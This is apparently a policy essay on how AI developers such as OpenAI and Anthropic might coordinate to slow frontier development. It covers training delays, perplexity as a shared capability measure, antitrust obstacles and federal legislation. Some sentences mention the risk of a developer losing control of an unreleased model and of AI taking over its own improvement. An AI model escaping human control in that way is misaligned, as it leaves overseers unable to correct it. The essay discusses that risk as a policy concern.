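OpenAI made one promise that didn't depend on what rivals did. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard, as its Preparedness Framework already required. Lehane also said OpenAI would start building voluntary industry standards "with or without government support", and that shared standards should cover when to slow or stop development. In June, OpenAI had put more emphasis on waiting for governments.

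### Anthropic's delay of November 30

Anthropic's six-week delay applied to pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, though several news reports described it as a pause in releases. Customers kept access to all the current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Because Anthropic's leader clause covers development as well as release, the delay was closer to that clause than a pause in releases would have been.

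It was a better signal than OpenAI's pauses in one respect. Amodei said no specific incident prompted it, so it is harder to explain as a response to a misbehaving model. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. That is probably harder to fake than a change of schedule, because the employees would know if they hadn't been moved.

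It isn't clear how much the delay cost. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. A single day's share price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement. But if investors do reward restraint, the delay is less convincing as a sacrifice, because even a company that planned to race might accept a delay that raised its share price. The reward would also make restraint easier to sustain. If it were worth more than 1 point, it would outweigh the gain from racing alone and turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

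When Anthropic delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks, it wanted other companies to follow (Gangwar, 2026). But neither the delay nor its possible extension depended on whether they did. Rivals therefore had no promise that Anthropic would wait longer if they joined, and no warning that it would resume early if they didn't. Anthropic might have had more influence if it had offered to extend the delay for each company that joined.

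### Shared limits and a common measure

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argued that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules.

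The proposal is closer to a joint rule than anything else the companies did that autumn. OpenAI said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it didn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. The lack of a specific limit would matter in both games, while the lack of a penalty would matter only in the prisoner's dilemma.

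OpenAI suggested perplexity as the common measure. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model always gives the actual next word a 25% probability, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words. At 50%, its perplexity is 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

OpenAI had already made a first move on measurement. On November 22, its chief scientist published the company's internal scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), although this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agreed that the disclosure had a real downside. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published that company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and described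 this as "responding in kind".

A rival matched this move more clearly than any other that autumn, but it was also the easiest to match, because Anthropic could see exactly what OpenAI had done and copy it within days, and neither company had to stop any work. This shows that the two can reciprocate, but not that they would if it meant giving up a lead.

Perplexity would also be an incomplete basis for a limit. Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage where models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's August pause affected only that stage, so it wouldn't have shown up in the company's perplexity scores, while Anthropic's November delay should. Developers would also have to test their models on the same text and count in the same units,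 since a company close to the limit would be tempted to choose a harder text, which makes any model look weaker.

A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thought perplexity was a much better measure than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A cap on computing power would miss those gains.

### Delayed releases and slower training

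Delaying a release helps limit misuse, because criminals get the model later. But only slower training reduces the dangers of the race itself, including the danger that a developer loses control of a model it never releases.

Pausing training would slow the race more than delaying a release, but rivals can see a delayed release much more easily. A pause is therefore harder to use as a signal of restraint, unless evaluators embedded at the developer can confirm it.

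Even a real delay in training may set a developer back by less than the length of the delay. Suppose a training run would take three months, and the developer's computing power doubles every six months. After a six-week wait, the developer has about 19% more computing power, so the same run takes about two and a half months. It finishes the model about a month late rather than six weeks late. If the developer uses the extra computing power to train a bigger model instead, the wait allows some time for safety work but results in a more capable system.

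### What competition law allows

Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, as illegal whatever the reason, and judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Nobody knows how a court would treat an agreement to delay better AI models, but customers could argue that it limited what the companies offered them.

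Good intentions may not be much of a defense in an antitrust case. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe construction, but the court held that the society couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down would be making much the same argument about a race. Slowing innovation has also led to an antitrust case before. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled.

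A company may legally slow down on its own, however, even if it does so because it saw a rival slow down. Courts don't treat parallel conduct as illegal without evidence of an agreement. Separate published frameworks are therefore much legally safer than a contract, even if their thresholds happen to match. Pachocki's proposal fits this approach, because Kaplan describes it as one companies could adopt individually.

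Public promises addressed to a rival carry more antitrust risk. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers. Its chief executive had told investors on a call how the company would set prices depending on what its only major competitor did. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, though the competitor hadn't agreed to anything. A promise about safeguards has a much better justification than one about prices, but a developer would probably still be safer saying "we will stop at this threshold until we have a strong safety argument" than "we will release fewer models if our competitors do".

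Parallel promises might be enough if developers are in an assurance game, where each needs to know only that the others will stop at the same point. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they need penalties, inspections and limits on leaving. These are hard to arrange without an explicit agreement, so the law is a bigger obstacle in this case.

Support from the White House wouldn't necessarily protect developers from antitrust claims. In 1940, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that oil companies could fix prices because federal officials had known about the scheme and tacitly approved it. Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance and say whether it intended to sue, but an exemption from Congress would be more secure. Limited exemptions have precedents. During the Covid pandemic, the federal government used the Defense Production Act to let companies coordinate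 supplies of medical equipment under its supervision, with some protection from antitrust claims.

An exemption could also give established companies cover to protect themselves from competition. If the leaders agreed to stop at the same capability level, they could sell their existing models for longer and worry less about being overtaken. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That appeals to the companies, but it also gives everyone else reason to be suspicious. Lehane says frontier rules should apply only to the handful of companies with the most capable models and shouldn't entrench incumbents, but those companies would also have the most influence over industry standards.

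A narrow exemption would reduce this risk. It could cover agreements on capability thresholds, safeguards and inspections, but not on prices, customers or wages. It could also expire after a year or two, require government observers at the companies' meetings, and let any newcomer join the agreements on the same terms.

### Whether legislation has to come first

The case for legislation is strongest if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would then gain by leaving a voluntary arrangement, and companies that had never joined could ignore it. A law can impose penalties on all of them without requiring any of them to trust a rival. Amodei has proposed a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules for pacing frontier development. Under his proposal, states could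 go further in most areas, and compliance wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused.

Governments can also act fast when they already have the power. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune. Within a couple of months, the government had held back the two closest rivals, which they had not managed to arrange between themselves. But the restrictions affected access to finished models, not training, and Fortune noted that there were few rules and little transparency.

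Lehane also wants mandatory federal rules, but argues that companies should start before Congress acts. Voluntary standards would complement the law, and states could meanwhile adopt similar safeguards that Congress might later turn into a national standard. This argument is especially good for measurement, because a law can't prohibit training beyond a capability threshold until somebody works out how to define one. OpenAI and Anthropic began comparing measures without waiting for legislators.

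Voluntary rules could also weaken the pressure for a law if companies presented them as proof that they were dealing with the problem. OpenAI's proposal would be poor proof until it includes a first limit. A voluntary limit would also have to last until the law replaced it, which may be difficult if developers expect the law to favor whoever is ahead. If the law restricted only new models, each developer would have a reason to cross the threshold just before the law took effect. Legislators could avoid this by requiring the same safeguards for models already trained.
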